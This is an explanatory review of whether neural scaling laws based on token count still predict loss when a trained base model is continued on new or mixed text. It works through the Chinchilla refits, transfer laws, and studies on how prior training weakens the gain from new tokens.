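# Do data-quantity scaling laws still predict performance in continued pre-training on mixed text?

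## What the original scaling laws predict, and what they assume about data

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts a neural network's error from the resources used to train it. For language models, the two most important quantities are the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), written N, and the amount of training text, written D. Developers fit the formula to many small training runs, then use it to predict the result of a large run before starting it. Most later work builds on two laws, published in 2020 and 2022. Both describe models that start from random parameters and train on text whose makeup stays the same throughout.

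Continued pre-training, also called continual pre-training, takes an already trained model, the base model, and goes on training it in the same way on new text, such as medical papers or program code. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law*, call this a dominant way of adapting general models to specialist fields, and argue that the quantity of data becomes an inadequate predictor of performance in continued pre-training. Judging that claim requires knowing what the older laws predict, and under which conditions.

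A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and D is the number of tokens. In pre-training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Error is usually measured by cross-entropy loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, so a lower loss is better. Validation loss is the same average on text held out from training. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens. Text has high perplexity when the model gives low probability to the tokens in it.

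In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by the same amount, regardless of the starting point. If error shrinks as 1/D^0.5, where D is the amount of data, quadrupling the data halves the error, whether D grows from one million to four million or from one billion to four billion. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. The exponents for language are small, so the line falls slowly.

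### The 2020 data law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave this formula for a large model with limited data:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095, with D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10^13 tokens.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" derives its law for dataset size, D, from a 36-layer network trained on fixed subsets of WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. The subsets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and each run ended once the test loss stopped falling. D is therefore the number of distinct tokens in the subset, which the model could train on more than once. Doubling D multiplies the loss by 2^−0.095, a cut of about 6 percent.

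Kaplan and colleagues also combined data and model size in one equation. It fitted well except on the smallest subset, about 20 million tokens, where a full pass through the data took only 40 parameter updates. Neither formula sets a minimum loss. Taken literally, this means the loss goes to zero as data grows, which is impossible because text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trends must eventually level off.

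### The Chinchilla law and its correction

Two years later a team at DeepMind put the floor in. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and proposed

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which corresponds to the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters. B/D^β, the data term, is the extra loss from taking a finite number of training steps on a finite sample. D counts the tokens processed in training, which nearly equals the number of distinct tokens because the runs covered less than one pass through the corpus. According to the theory of stochastic optimization, the data term can shrink no faster than 1/D^0.5, and the fitted term shrinks more slowly than that.

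They fitted the five constants by minimizing the gap between predicted and observed log loss, using the Huber loss to limit the influence of outlying runs. This gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The law is popularly named after Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher for the same computing budget. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

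The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the published constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and fitted the same equation again. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. These differed from the published values for two reasons. The original optimizer had stopped before it converged, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The published β had also been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had used 20 for Chinchilla itself. The corrected constants imply about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal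 Scaling*, then found that the parameter counts in the original paper are ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that this doesn't meaningfully change the fitted constants or the ratio.

The data exponent, β, is uncertain. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted 217 of the smaller Chinchilla runs and got a β between 0.41 and 0.46, depending on which measure of misfit they minimized.

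| Fit to the Chinchilla runs | E | α | β | Cut in the data term per doubling of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 18% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Czech and colleagues, Huber loss | 1.83 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 25% |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error | 1.91 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 27% |

In these fits, a higher loss floor goes with a steeper exponent, because a change in one can offset a change in the other over a limited range of D. Two fits to the same experiments gave exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, so a difference of that size is not enough to show that continued pre-training changed the exponent.

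The floor also explains much of the gap between 0.095 and 0.28. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving it out can make an exponent look less than half its true size. When a floor is present, the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is β times the data term's share of the loss. Under the published Chinchilla constants, that share is 37 percent for a network of 700 million parameters, about the size that Kaplan's team used, at one billion tokens. The slope is then 0.28 × 0.37, or about 0.10, which is close to 0.095. The agreement is only rough because the two teams used different text and different tokenizers.

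### Diminishing returns and misprediction

For a model with one billion parameters, the published Chinchilla constants give a size term of 0.354, which does not depend on the amount of data. With β = 0.28, each doubling of the data multiplies the data term by 2^−0.28, or 0.82.

| Training tokens | Data term | Predicted loss | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.342 | 2.386 | |
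| 200 billion | 0.281 | 2.325 | 0.060 |
| 400 billion | 0.232 | 2.276 | 0.050 |
| 800 billion | 0.191 | 2.235 | 0.041 |

The first doubling adds 100 billion tokens and lowers the total loss by 2.5 percent, which takes perplexity from 10.9 to 10.2. The third adds 400 billion tokens and lowers the loss by less. Halving the data term takes about twelve times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same general point, that doubling the model or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. Kaplan and colleagues had already concluded that power laws mean diminishing returns.

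The scaling law predicts that gains shrink as data grows, so a developer who doubles a medical corpus and sees little improvement has not yet learned whether the law holds. That depends on whether the gain shrank by more or less than the law predicts. Liu and colleagues go from "the marginal gains diminish" to "quantity predicts badly" in a single sentence, but the second claim does not follow from the first.

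One sign of misprediction is a changed exponent, meaning that the data term falls at a different rate from the one in the fit. If the true β is 0.34 and the forecast uses 0.28, the data term is wrong by a factor of 1.3 after a hundredfold increase in data, and the error grows with further extrapolation. Another sign is a changed floor, where the curve has the expected shape but levels off at the wrong height. A third is that two corpora with the same number of tokens yield different losses. No choice of constants can fix this within the formula, because the token count, D, is its only variable for the data. Even if each corpus followed its own power law perfectly, token count would not help in choosing between them.

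Researchers disagree about how much the constants can vary before the law counts as broken. In *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws*, Su, Tian and colleagues (2024) confirmed the form of the 2020 equations for models of up to 33 billion parameters, but found that the constants shift considerably with the data distribution, tokenizer and context length. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) takes the stricter view that the exponents are fixed, at one third for data, and only the coefficients differ. A fit to reconstructed Chinchilla runs that did not fix the data exponent in advance gave 0.34, which is consistent with this view. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) instead computes the data exponent from two properties of the corpus: how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with longer context, and how quickly correlations between distant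 tokens fade. The loss curves of small models trained on WikiText matched the computed value. If that derivation is right, corpora with different statistics can have different exponents.

Barkeshli and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether scaling exponents depend on the data. They trained small networks on language and on progressively simpler artificial imitations of it. The model-size exponent changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. On random walks through a network of nodes, which barely resemble language, the data exponent was about 0.75. If only the coefficients change in continued pre-training, a few short runs on the new corpus are enough to recalibrate the forecast, but if the exponents change too, those runs must also estimate a slope, which is much harder.

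The remaining sign of failure, errors that grow outside the fitted range, is the easiest to misread, because a badly designed fit produces it without any fault in the data. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, worked out why. Many teams train all their small models at one fixed ratio, say D = 20N. Put D = kN into the Chinchilla formula, let α and β be equal, as they nearly are, and the two terms collapse into one:

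A/N^α + B/(kN)^α = (A + B/k^α) / N^α.

The runs determine the sum in brackets but barely constrain A and B individually. Very different pairs of values for A and B fit the runs equally well but give different predictions at other ratios. In experiments with about 1,900 small models on five corpora, fits from runs that did not lie along fixed ratios gave better predictions on held-out models in 97 percent of comparisons. Of 24 published designs the team checked, 13 failed its test for adequate spread.

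Continued pre-training keeps N fixed and adds tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters rises. A law fitted at one fixed ratio may therefore be badly wrong, even if the new text were identical to the old. A fair test varies D at the model size in question. With N fixed, E and A/N^α merge into a single constant, leaving a curve with that constant, one coefficient and one exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues prefer such one-variable fits because they found that the two-variable Chinchilla formula often fits markedly worse.

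### What "uniformly informative data" means

The Chinchilla law requires the average token to stay the same as D grows, so that the second hundred billion tokens are a sample from the same mixture as the first. Liu and colleagues attribute a stronger assumption to the classical laws, that of "uniformly informative data", in which each token contributes equally to learning. Read literally, this is too strong, because the Chinchilla corpus combined sources whose tokens presumably differ in how much they teach a model: 45 percent filtered web pages, 30 percent books, 10 percent news, 10 percent from the web corpus C4, 4 percent code and 1 percent Wikipedia. Su and colleagues state the requirement more carefully. The training text is spread evenly over the training steps, is never used twice, and has a quality that does not depend on how much of it there is.

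Mixed text can satisfy the assumption if its composition stays constant. The phrase also covers several other conditions that can fail separately.

The Chinchilla law assumes that every training token gives the model new information. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) states the condition explicitly, which is that every token is unique and the model sees it only once. Even in 2022, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model departed from this slightly, because it was trained on its Wikipedia data 3.4 times. Continued pre-training often breaks the condition, though it need not. Specialist corpora are small, so developers are tempted to repeat them, and the base model may already have been trained on some of the "new" text.

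The original scaling laws assume that all training text comes from one distribution. Continued pre-training breaks this assumption by design, since the text changes when the second stage begins. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4 and on GitHub code, found nearly the same split of computing budget between parameters and tokens, and concluded that their results did not depend on the dataset. But the best split depends only on α/(α + β), which is unchanged if both exponents double, and it carries no information about the loss floor. Two corpora can therefore have the same best split but reach different losses with the same budget. Each run also used a single corpus throughout, so none tested a switch.

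The original scaling laws assume that the test text resembles the training text. The Chinchilla fit used the smoothed training loss in place of loss on a separate test set, which is sound as long as every batch is fresh text from the same source. Loss can vary widely between kinds of text. The finished Chinchilla model scored 0.34 bits per byte (a form of loss that does not depend on the tokenizer) on GitHub code and 0.67 on general web pages. Kaplan and colleagues found that models trained only on WebText2 improved on books and Wikipedia in parallel with WebText2, at a roughly constant penalty, but those models kept training on one source. After a switch to a new domain, the developer cares about loss on that domain and usually on the old one as well, and the original experiments do not show that the two will keep moving together.

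**The Chinchilla law assumes a learning-rate schedule matched to the length of the run.** The learning rate sets the size of each parameter update, and Hoffmann and colleagues lowered it tenfold along a cosine curve over each run. When the curve was more than 25 percent longer than the run, the final loss was noticeably worse. The loss halfway through a long run is therefore higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point, so D in the law means the planned length. They give this as one reason the 2020 team, which used the same schedule for all its models, underrated the value of data. A base model has usually finished its schedule, so a developer who continues training it must either raise the learning rate again or go on with small updates, and neither is equivalent to a single longer run planned from the start.

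**Random initialization.** Every continued run breaks this condition, whatever its text, because it starts from a trained model. The data term, B/D^β, grows without limit as D approaches zero. This is tolerable for an untrained network, since the law doesn't cover the first steps of training, but a base model has a finite loss on the new corpus before it has seen any of it. Suppose the first stage used D1 = 1 trillion tokens and the new corpus adds D2 = 10 billion. If the developer enters only the new tokens, the published constants give a data term of 0.65, which ignores everything the model learned in the first stage. Entering the sum, 1.01 trillion, gives a data term of 0.18 and a predicted loss reduction of 0.0005 from the new corpus. That reduction would be about right for 10 billion more tokens of the old mixture, but it could be far too low for text on a subject the base model hardly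 knows.

Neither way of counting gives a forecast for continued pre-training on mixed text, and the original laws provide no third way. The loss of one base model on one new corpus may still fall as a power of D2, with new constants fitted from a few runs. The 2020 and 2022 experiments cannot show whether it does, because all of their models were trained from scratch.

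## Where token count still predicts loss: one base model and one new corpus

For one base model and one new corpus, the Chinchilla law reduces to a constant plus the data term, L = C + B/D2^β, where D2 is the number of new tokens. *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports* (2026) uses this reduced law to interpret loss curves but does not fit it. Other researchers have fitted similar curves, and their results are the best evidence that quantity still predicts loss. Their main difficulty was that a base model has already been trained before it sees any new tokens.

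### Measuring prior training in units of new data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of pre-training as an equivalent amount of new data. They trained transformers of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pre-training on English web pages, books and Wikipedia. They called the second stage fine-tuning, but it was continued pre-training, because the models were trained to predict the next token of unlabelled code.

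*Scaling Laws for Transfer* measures transfer by training a pre-trained model on D2 characters of Python until its held-out loss stops improving. It then finds how much Python a model of the same size needs to reach that loss when trained from scratch. Subtracting D2 from this amount gives the effective data transferred, D_T. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, D_T was about 1,000 times D2.

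For models pre-trained on English text, D_T followed a power law in both variables:

D_T = 1.9 × 10^4 × D2^0.18 × N^0.38.

The fit held across four orders of magnitude in model size and three in data. For the 40-million-parameter example, it gives a D_T of about 470 times D2, the right order of magnitude. Ten times more Python multiplies D_T by 1.5, and a model ten times larger multiplies it by 2.4. A tenfold increase in model size therefore raises D_T roughly as much as a hundredfold increase in Python.

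Hernandez and colleagues suggested replacing the dataset size in the 2020 scaling law with D_T. When data is the bottleneck, the small exponent on D2 then makes the loss fall slowly, with an exponent of 0.18 × 0.095, or about 0.017. Doubling the Python data would lower the loss by 1.2 percent, compared with 6 percent for a model trained from scratch. The substitution is tentative because the 2020 equation fitted their from-scratch Python runs poorly.

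Hernandez and colleagues also pre-trained models on an equal mix of text and code in programming languages other than Python. The exponent on N was again 0.38, but the constant was eleven times larger and the exponent on D2 fell to 0.096. These models, being closer to the target, transferred more, but their transfer grew proportionally less as Python data increased. The researchers proposed the D2 exponent as a measure of the distance between two kinds of text.

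Some Python may have been hidden in the English corpus, which would make the transfer look larger than it was. The larger models started out about as good at Python as if 0.3 percent of their English corpus had been Python. To test this, the team added that much Python to the corpus. If hidden code had explained the whole effect, effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from English.

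The law covers only what the team called the low-data regime, where D2 is at most a tenth of the data needed to get within 1 percent of the best loss for that model size. Beyond that regime the fit broke down, especially for models pre-trained on code. The loss curves nearly overlap there, so a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in data. Some small models did worse than models trained from scratch, an effect the team called ossification. Python was also the only target they tried.

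Effective data still has to be turned into a loss. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, did this for a fixed model with the formula

L = B/(D_l + D2^β) + E,

where D_l stands for the relevant data the model has already learned. With no new data the formula gives a finite loss, B/D_l + E, as a base model requires. They fine-tuned 30 models on translation, summarization and instruction-following, using between 200 and 1.6 million examples. Their formula missed the log loss by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.036 for a plain power law with the same number of constants.

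The improvement comes from small datasets, where the loss on logarithmic axes falls slowly at first and then more steeply. A plain power law with a floor can only become flatter. The numbers do not apply to continued pre-training because this was supervised training on inputs paired with answers, but a law for continued pre-training also needs a finite loss at D2 = 0. Lin and colleagues fitted separate constants for each model and dataset, so the good fits show that data quantity predicts loss within each pair.

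### One base model on five corpora

The Python experiments could not show how much the slope depends on the new text. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied the text while keeping the model size fixed. The base models were 15 checkpoints from the pre-training of one 2.8-billion-parameter model, Pythia. Barnett trained each checkpoint on ten sizes of dataset from each of five corpora, 750 runs in all, and fitted

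L = (A/D1^a + G)/D2^b + E.

D1 is the amount of pre-training, counted here in steps of about two million tokens. G is the transfer gap, the part of the coefficient on new data that would remain after unlimited pre-training. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the fitted constants to the final Pythia checkpoint.

| New corpus | Exponent b | Transfer gap G | Floor E | Fall in loss as D2 goes from 10 to 1,100 |
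|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 0.123 | 2.57 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Statistics textbook | 0.126 | 1.31 | 1.37 | 0.47 |
| Enron emails | 0.159 | 0.60 | 1.37 | 0.26 |
| House cat genome | 0.228 | 0.55 | 2.68 | 0.22 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.059 | 0.17 | 1.76 | 0.04 |

More data helped least on the mathematics papers. Each doubling removed only 4 percent of the loss above the floor, which was already small. Longer pre-training helped much more on that corpus. The cat genome had the steepest exponent but still gained little, because most of its loss is floor. Barnett attributes this to the sequence having little structure for a model to learn. The genome runs were also erratic, so their constants are less reliable.

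Prior exposure to the same documents does not explain the pattern. The Enron emails were in Pythia's training data and the mathematics papers were too recent to have been included, yet the emails had the higher exponent. A high exponent alone is a poor guide to the benefit, which also depends on the coefficient.

The 95 percent interval for the exponent is 0.038 to 0.070 on the mathematics papers and 0.096 to 0.151 on the encyclopedia. The intervals do not overlap, which counts against the view that the data exponent is the same for all text. But the datasets were very small. Barnett gives their sizes as 10 to 1,100 tokens, although the paper elsewhere calls the same variable a number of data points. Even if each point filled the model's 256-token window, the largest set would hold under 300,000 tokens. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) suggests that several earlier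 fine-tuning studies missed saturation because they used too few tokens, and Barnett's study may have missed it for the same reason.

Barnett tested forecasts by fitting the equation to smaller amounts of pre-training and new data, then predicting the loss at larger amounts. On the encyclopedia, the typical error was about 0.13, while the loss fell by 0.87 across the range. Dropping the loss floor from the equation left the error unchanged, so these runs do not show where the loss would level off.

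### From English to Chinese

Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Language Barriers*, worked at a scale much closer to ordinary pre-training. At each of 40 model sizes, from about 40 million to 5.5 billion parameters, they compared a Chinese model trained from scratch with one that started from an English model. Every run used about 20 tokens per parameter and the same form of learning-rate schedule.

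The 5.5-billion-parameter model that started from English needed 70 billion Chinese tokens to match the loss of the from-scratch model after 110 billion, a saving of 36 percent. Savings across the experiments ranged from 25 to 50 percent. These figures exclude the English training, which took about another 110 billion tokens at this size, so a developer saves tokens only if someone has already trained the base model.

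To describe the continued runs, Zheng and colleagues let model size affect the data term:

L = E + A/N^α + B′/(D2^β′ × N^γ).

They kept E, A and α from the from-scratch fit, reasoning that the entropy of Chinese text and the capacity of a given network do not depend on where training starts.

| Fit | E | A | α | Data coefficient | Data exponent | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1.55 | 420 | 0.40 | 719.5 | 0.30 | none |
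| Continued from English | 1.55 | 420 | 0.40 | 433.3 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The positive γ means a larger model benefits more from the same number of new tokens. For a single base model, N^γ is constant, so the formula is again a plain power law in D2, with a lower exponent.

The evidence for the extra term is moderate. Adding the term reduced the fitting error on the continued runs from 0.0108 to 0.0093. On the from-scratch runs, where it should make no difference, Zheng and colleagues report that the error rose slightly, from 0.0090 to 0.0094. Adding a free constant cannot worsen a fully optimized fit, so their optimizer evidently missed the best fit by about 0.0004. The improvement on the continued runs is nearly four times that amount.

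The published constants do not reproduce the headline result. At 5.5 billion parameters, they give a data term of 0.49 after 70 billion continued tokens and 0.35 after 110 billion from-scratch tokens, though the measured losses were equal. They also predict that the continued model would fall behind the from-scratch model after only about 10 billion tokens. Rounding of the exponents can explain only part of this discrepancy, so the measured savings are better evidence than calculations from the formula, which should be treated with caution.

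One such calculation is the compute-optimal split, the division of a computing budget between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss. Training takes about 6 × N × D2 arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget C, a larger model means fewer tokens. Replacing D2 by C/(6N) turns the data term into a constant times N^(β′−γ). Its exponent is 0.12, compared with 0.30 from scratch, so adding parameters at the expense of tokens costs less than it used to. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

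N ∝ C^(β′/(α+β′−γ)) = C^0.385 and D2 ∝ C^0.615.

For training from scratch, the exponents are 0.429 for parameters and 0.571 for tokens. With a budget of 10^21 operations, the full formulas give an optimum of about 330 million parameters and 500 billion tokens from scratch, but 580 million parameters and 290 billion tokens when continuing from an English model. Zheng and colleagues concluded that continued pre-training favours larger models over larger datasets.

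At the budgets Zheng and colleagues studied, the recommended model is larger for continued pre-training than for training from scratch, but the gap narrows as the budget grows. Recommended size scales with compute to the power 0.385 in continued pre-training and 0.429 from scratch. The ratio between the two sizes therefore falls from 2.2 at 10^19 operations to 1.8 at 10^21, and would reach 1 near 4 × 10^26. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their larger base models had been trained on more English, which also favours large models in this comparison. The fit cannot separate the benefit of size from the benefit of longer pre-training.

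Zheng and colleagues expected continued pre-training to keep its lead over from-scratch training for perhaps several orders of magnitude more training. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, found that the lead ended much sooner. They trained two-billion-parameter models on single languages, either from scratch or from a multilingual base. The continued models led at first, but the from-scratch models overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. That is at least 72 tokens per parameter, while the Chinese runs ended at 20. Longpre and colleagues also used a multilingual base rather than an English one, and they do not explain the crossover. A continued run can follow its own power law and still be overtaken if its loss falls more slowly as tokens are added.

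### Can one short run show saturation?

Few developers can afford to train 40 model sizes. A cheaper method is to train once and record the loss along the way. Ponnock (2025) did this in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, using company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Ponnock trained Llama-3.2 models of one and three billion parameters for a single pass over 400 million tokens and measured the loss on held-out filings about every 25 million tokens. On logarithmic axes, the results for both models lay close to a straight line with a shallow slope.

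Ponnock also reports that the curves began to flatten at roughly 250 million tokens, and suggests that the models were running out of things to learn from the filings. Other passages of the paper put the start of diminishing returns at 200 or 300 million. The disagreement is unsurprising, because a straight line on logarithmic axes has no bend. On ordinary axes, the same curve seems to flatten somewhere, and the apparent place depends on how far the plot extends. Because the slope is so shallow, each doubling of the data lowers the loss by nearly the same amount. The law therefore predicts that about two thirds of the improvement between 50 and 400 million tokens will come before 200 million, since two of the three doublings occur by then.

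Xie, Aggarwal and Ahmad (2023), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models*, trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 24 billion tokens of financial news and filings. Their loss also dropped sharply at first and then flattened gradually, over a run 60 times as long. The shape of the loss curve alone is therefore not enough to establish a limit at 250 million tokens. This does not prove that Ponnock's runs would have kept improving, because the model and corpus were different.

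In a small experiment in *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (Faroz, 2025), a 125-million-parameter model levelled off at a training loss of 2.12 in a run of 400 million tokens on educational web pages. A separate run of one billion tokens from the same base model reached 2.03. The learning rate fell towards the end of each run, so the first plateau may have reflected the schedule more than the text.

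Ponnock kept the learning rate constant, which avoids that problem but means no checkpoint is equivalent to a finished run with a decaying rate. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for fitting. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that fits to whole training curves predicted losses much better than fits to final losses alone. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found that intermediate checkpoints only sometimes made fits more stable. Checkpoints from one run also share the same starting weights and order of text, so sixteen of them provide less information than sixteen separate runs would.

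The larger obstacle is the short range of token counts. Suppose the loss falls by 0.05 between 50 and 400 million tokens. A curve with an exponent of 0.05 and one with an exponent of 0.30 can both pass through the two endpoints and differ by at most about 0.003 in between. Ponnock treats variations of around 0.01 in the loss on general text as noise, so similarly precise measurements would not be enough to distinguish the curves. Yet after 400 million tokens the shallow curve can eventually fall by another 0.46, while the steep one can fall by only 0.06, which would mean the corpus is close to exhausted.

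Even if the plateau is real, it could have several explanations. Ponnock attributes the shallow slope to the regular, repetitive language of filings. The Finnish study interprets a flat curve on familiar kinds of text as the tail of a longer curve that began in pre-training. It takes a steep drop on legal and medical text as a sign that the base model had probably not seen such data. Llama may likewise have already learned the style of filings in pre-training. Very small parameter updates could also flatten the curve.

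One short run can therefore show that improvement has slowed, but not that it has saturated. A better test would fit the curve on data up to 200 million tokens, forecast the loss at 400 million and at several billion, and complete separate runs of those lengths. If the measured gains fell short of the forecast by more than the variation between repeated runs, the law would have failed. Ponnock fitted all the checkpoints at once, so the straight line describes the run but doesn't test a forecast.

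### What these experiments hold constant

The composition of the new text stayed fixed in every run, and the test text came from the same source as the training text. Most of the experiments also held the base model's pre-training fixed. Zheng and colleagues trained every base model on about 20 English tokens per parameter, and Hernandez and colleagues trained theirs to convergence. *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws* (Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues, 2025) points out that laws for continued pre-training typically assume a fixed pre-training budget, which limits their use for base models trained longer or shorter. Barnett varied that budget, but only at one model size and with tiny datasets.

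With all this fixed, a developer can run a few trials on part of a corpus and estimate how much the rest will lower the loss. Hernandez and colleagues suggested using 1 percent and 10 percent of the available data. The resulting constants apply only to that base model and corpus. For the same Pythia model, going from 10 to 1,100 tokens lowered the fitted loss about twenty times as much on the fictional encyclopedia as on the mathematics papers.

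## How the base model's earlier training weakens the effect of new tokens

Scaling-law constants fitted for one base model may not hold for another that has had a longer first stage of training. Base models differ widely in D1, their number of first-stage tokens. Llama-2-7B was pre-trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, and the similarly sized Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*). A longer-trained model usually starts with a lower loss on a new corpus. Several teams have found that it then gains less from each new token, and have proposed laws to predict how much less.

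### An exponent that falls as D1 grows

Liew and Kato, in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, proposed this law for the loss on the new text:

L = A × D1^(−α1) × D2^(−α2 + α3 ln D1) + E.

For a single base model, D1 is constant and the formula is the familiar power law in D2 with a floor. The coefficient, A × D1^(−α1), shrinks as D1 grows, so longer first-stage training lowers the starting loss. But the exponent, α2 − α3 ln D1, shrinks too, so each doubling of the new data removes a smaller fraction of the loss above the floor. Taking logarithms separates the two effects:

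ln(L − E) = ln A − α1 ln D1 − α2 ln D2 + α3 ln D1 ln D2.

The last term, which Liew and Kato call the interaction term, makes new tokens lower the loss less when the base model has trained on more old tokens, and vice versa. Without this term, old and new tokens would lower the loss independently of each other.

The form came from experiments in which Liew and Kato pre-trained models on web text, saved them at various values of D1, and continued training each one on either code or web pages about mathematics. For a model with 100 million parameters, they combined five values of D1 with five of D2. At each D1, the loss on code followed a power law in D2, and the fitted exponent fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of D1. The study has over 450 runs, on models from 15 million to 1 billion parameters. Some runs test model growth, in which the developer enlarges a trained model, for example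 by stacking a second copy of its layers, and then trains it further. The exponent also fell in those runs, and more sharply.

Liew and Kato compared their law with three simpler ones, each with a fixed exponent on D2. They left out one run at a time, fitted each law to the rest and predicted the omitted run's loss. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for the 100-million-parameter model, in thousandths.

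| Form of the law | Code | Mathematics | Code mixed with 25% old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product with interaction term | 1.573 | 1.737 | 0.987 |
| Product without it | 2.095 | 3.147 | 2.222 |
| Barnett's form, with a transfer gap | 2.245 | 3.340 | 2.223 |
| Sum of separate terms for D1 and D2 | 3.913 | 7.443 | 4.646 |

The sum does worst because it treats new tokens as removing the same amount of loss regardless of the base model's earlier training. Barnett's form does no better than the plain product, so including the transfer gap that Barnett measured on very small datasets does not improve predictions here. The interaction term reduces the error by a quarter on code and by nearly half on mathematics, but even without it the product's error is only two or three thousandths. Leaving out single runs mainly tests whether a law can predict runs within the grid, which is easier than forecasting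 beyond it.

### How large the effect is

For code, Liew and Kato give α1 = 0.106, α2 = 0.146 and α3 = 0.004. These constants imply the following exponents.

| First-stage tokens D1 | Exponent on D2 | Cut in loss above the floor per doubling of D2 | Cut from 100 times more D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.063 | 4.3% | 25% |
| 10 billion | 0.054 | 3.7% | 22% |
| 1 trillion | 0.035 | 2.4% | 15% |

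The last row is an extrapolation far beyond the runs on this model. A developer who measured the exponent on the 1-billion-token base model and applied it to the 10-billion-token one would underestimate the loss above the floor by about 4 percent after a hundredfold increase in D2. If the second base model had been trained on a trillion tokens, the error would be about 12 percent. This is misprediction in the strict sense because the slope itself has changed, but the error is small unless the two base models have very different training histories.

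The constants are also imprecise. Because α3 is reported to only one significant digit, the exponent at 10 billion tokens could be anywhere between 0.042 and 0.066. The rounded constants for mathematics are unusable, since they imply that new data stops helping once D1 reaches about 8 billion. With 25 percent old text mixed into the code, the exponent at 10 billion tokens is about 0.21, four times the value for pure code. Such a large difference probably reflects the trade-off between floor and exponent in the fit more than faster learning. But with or without the old text, ten times more first-stage training lowers the exponent by about 15 percent.

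Long extrapolations magnify this imprecision. Liew and Kato also fitted a version with a term for model size, B/N^β, to their code runs. In an earlier version of the paper, they used it to predict that a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on code would need about 300 billion tokens of code to overtake one first trained on 10 trillion tokens of web text. That prediction depends on a digit of α3 that the published table omits. With the printed value of 0.001, the code-only model never catches up, but with 0.0015 it does so after about 400 billion tokens.

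A smaller exponent also changes the best use of a computing budget C. In the version of the law that includes model size, the best D2 grows as C^(β/(β + α)), where α is the reduced exponent on D2. The longer the first stage, the larger the share of any extra compute that should go to tokens. Zheng and colleagues' fit for Chinese also has a lower data exponent after English pre-training, which suggests the same shift toward tokens. Liew and Kato have not tested this recommendation.

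### The predicted crossover

Because of the interaction term, ten times more first-stage training multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−α1 + α3 ln D2) at a given D2. For code, this reduces that loss by 5 percent at 1 billion new tokens and 3 percent at 10 billion, and the benefit disappears when ln D2 = α1/α3, at about 320 billion tokens. Beyond that point, the law predicts that the longer-trained base model ends up with the higher loss. Rounding of α3 alone means this crossover could fall anywhere between 17 billion and 14 trillion tokens.

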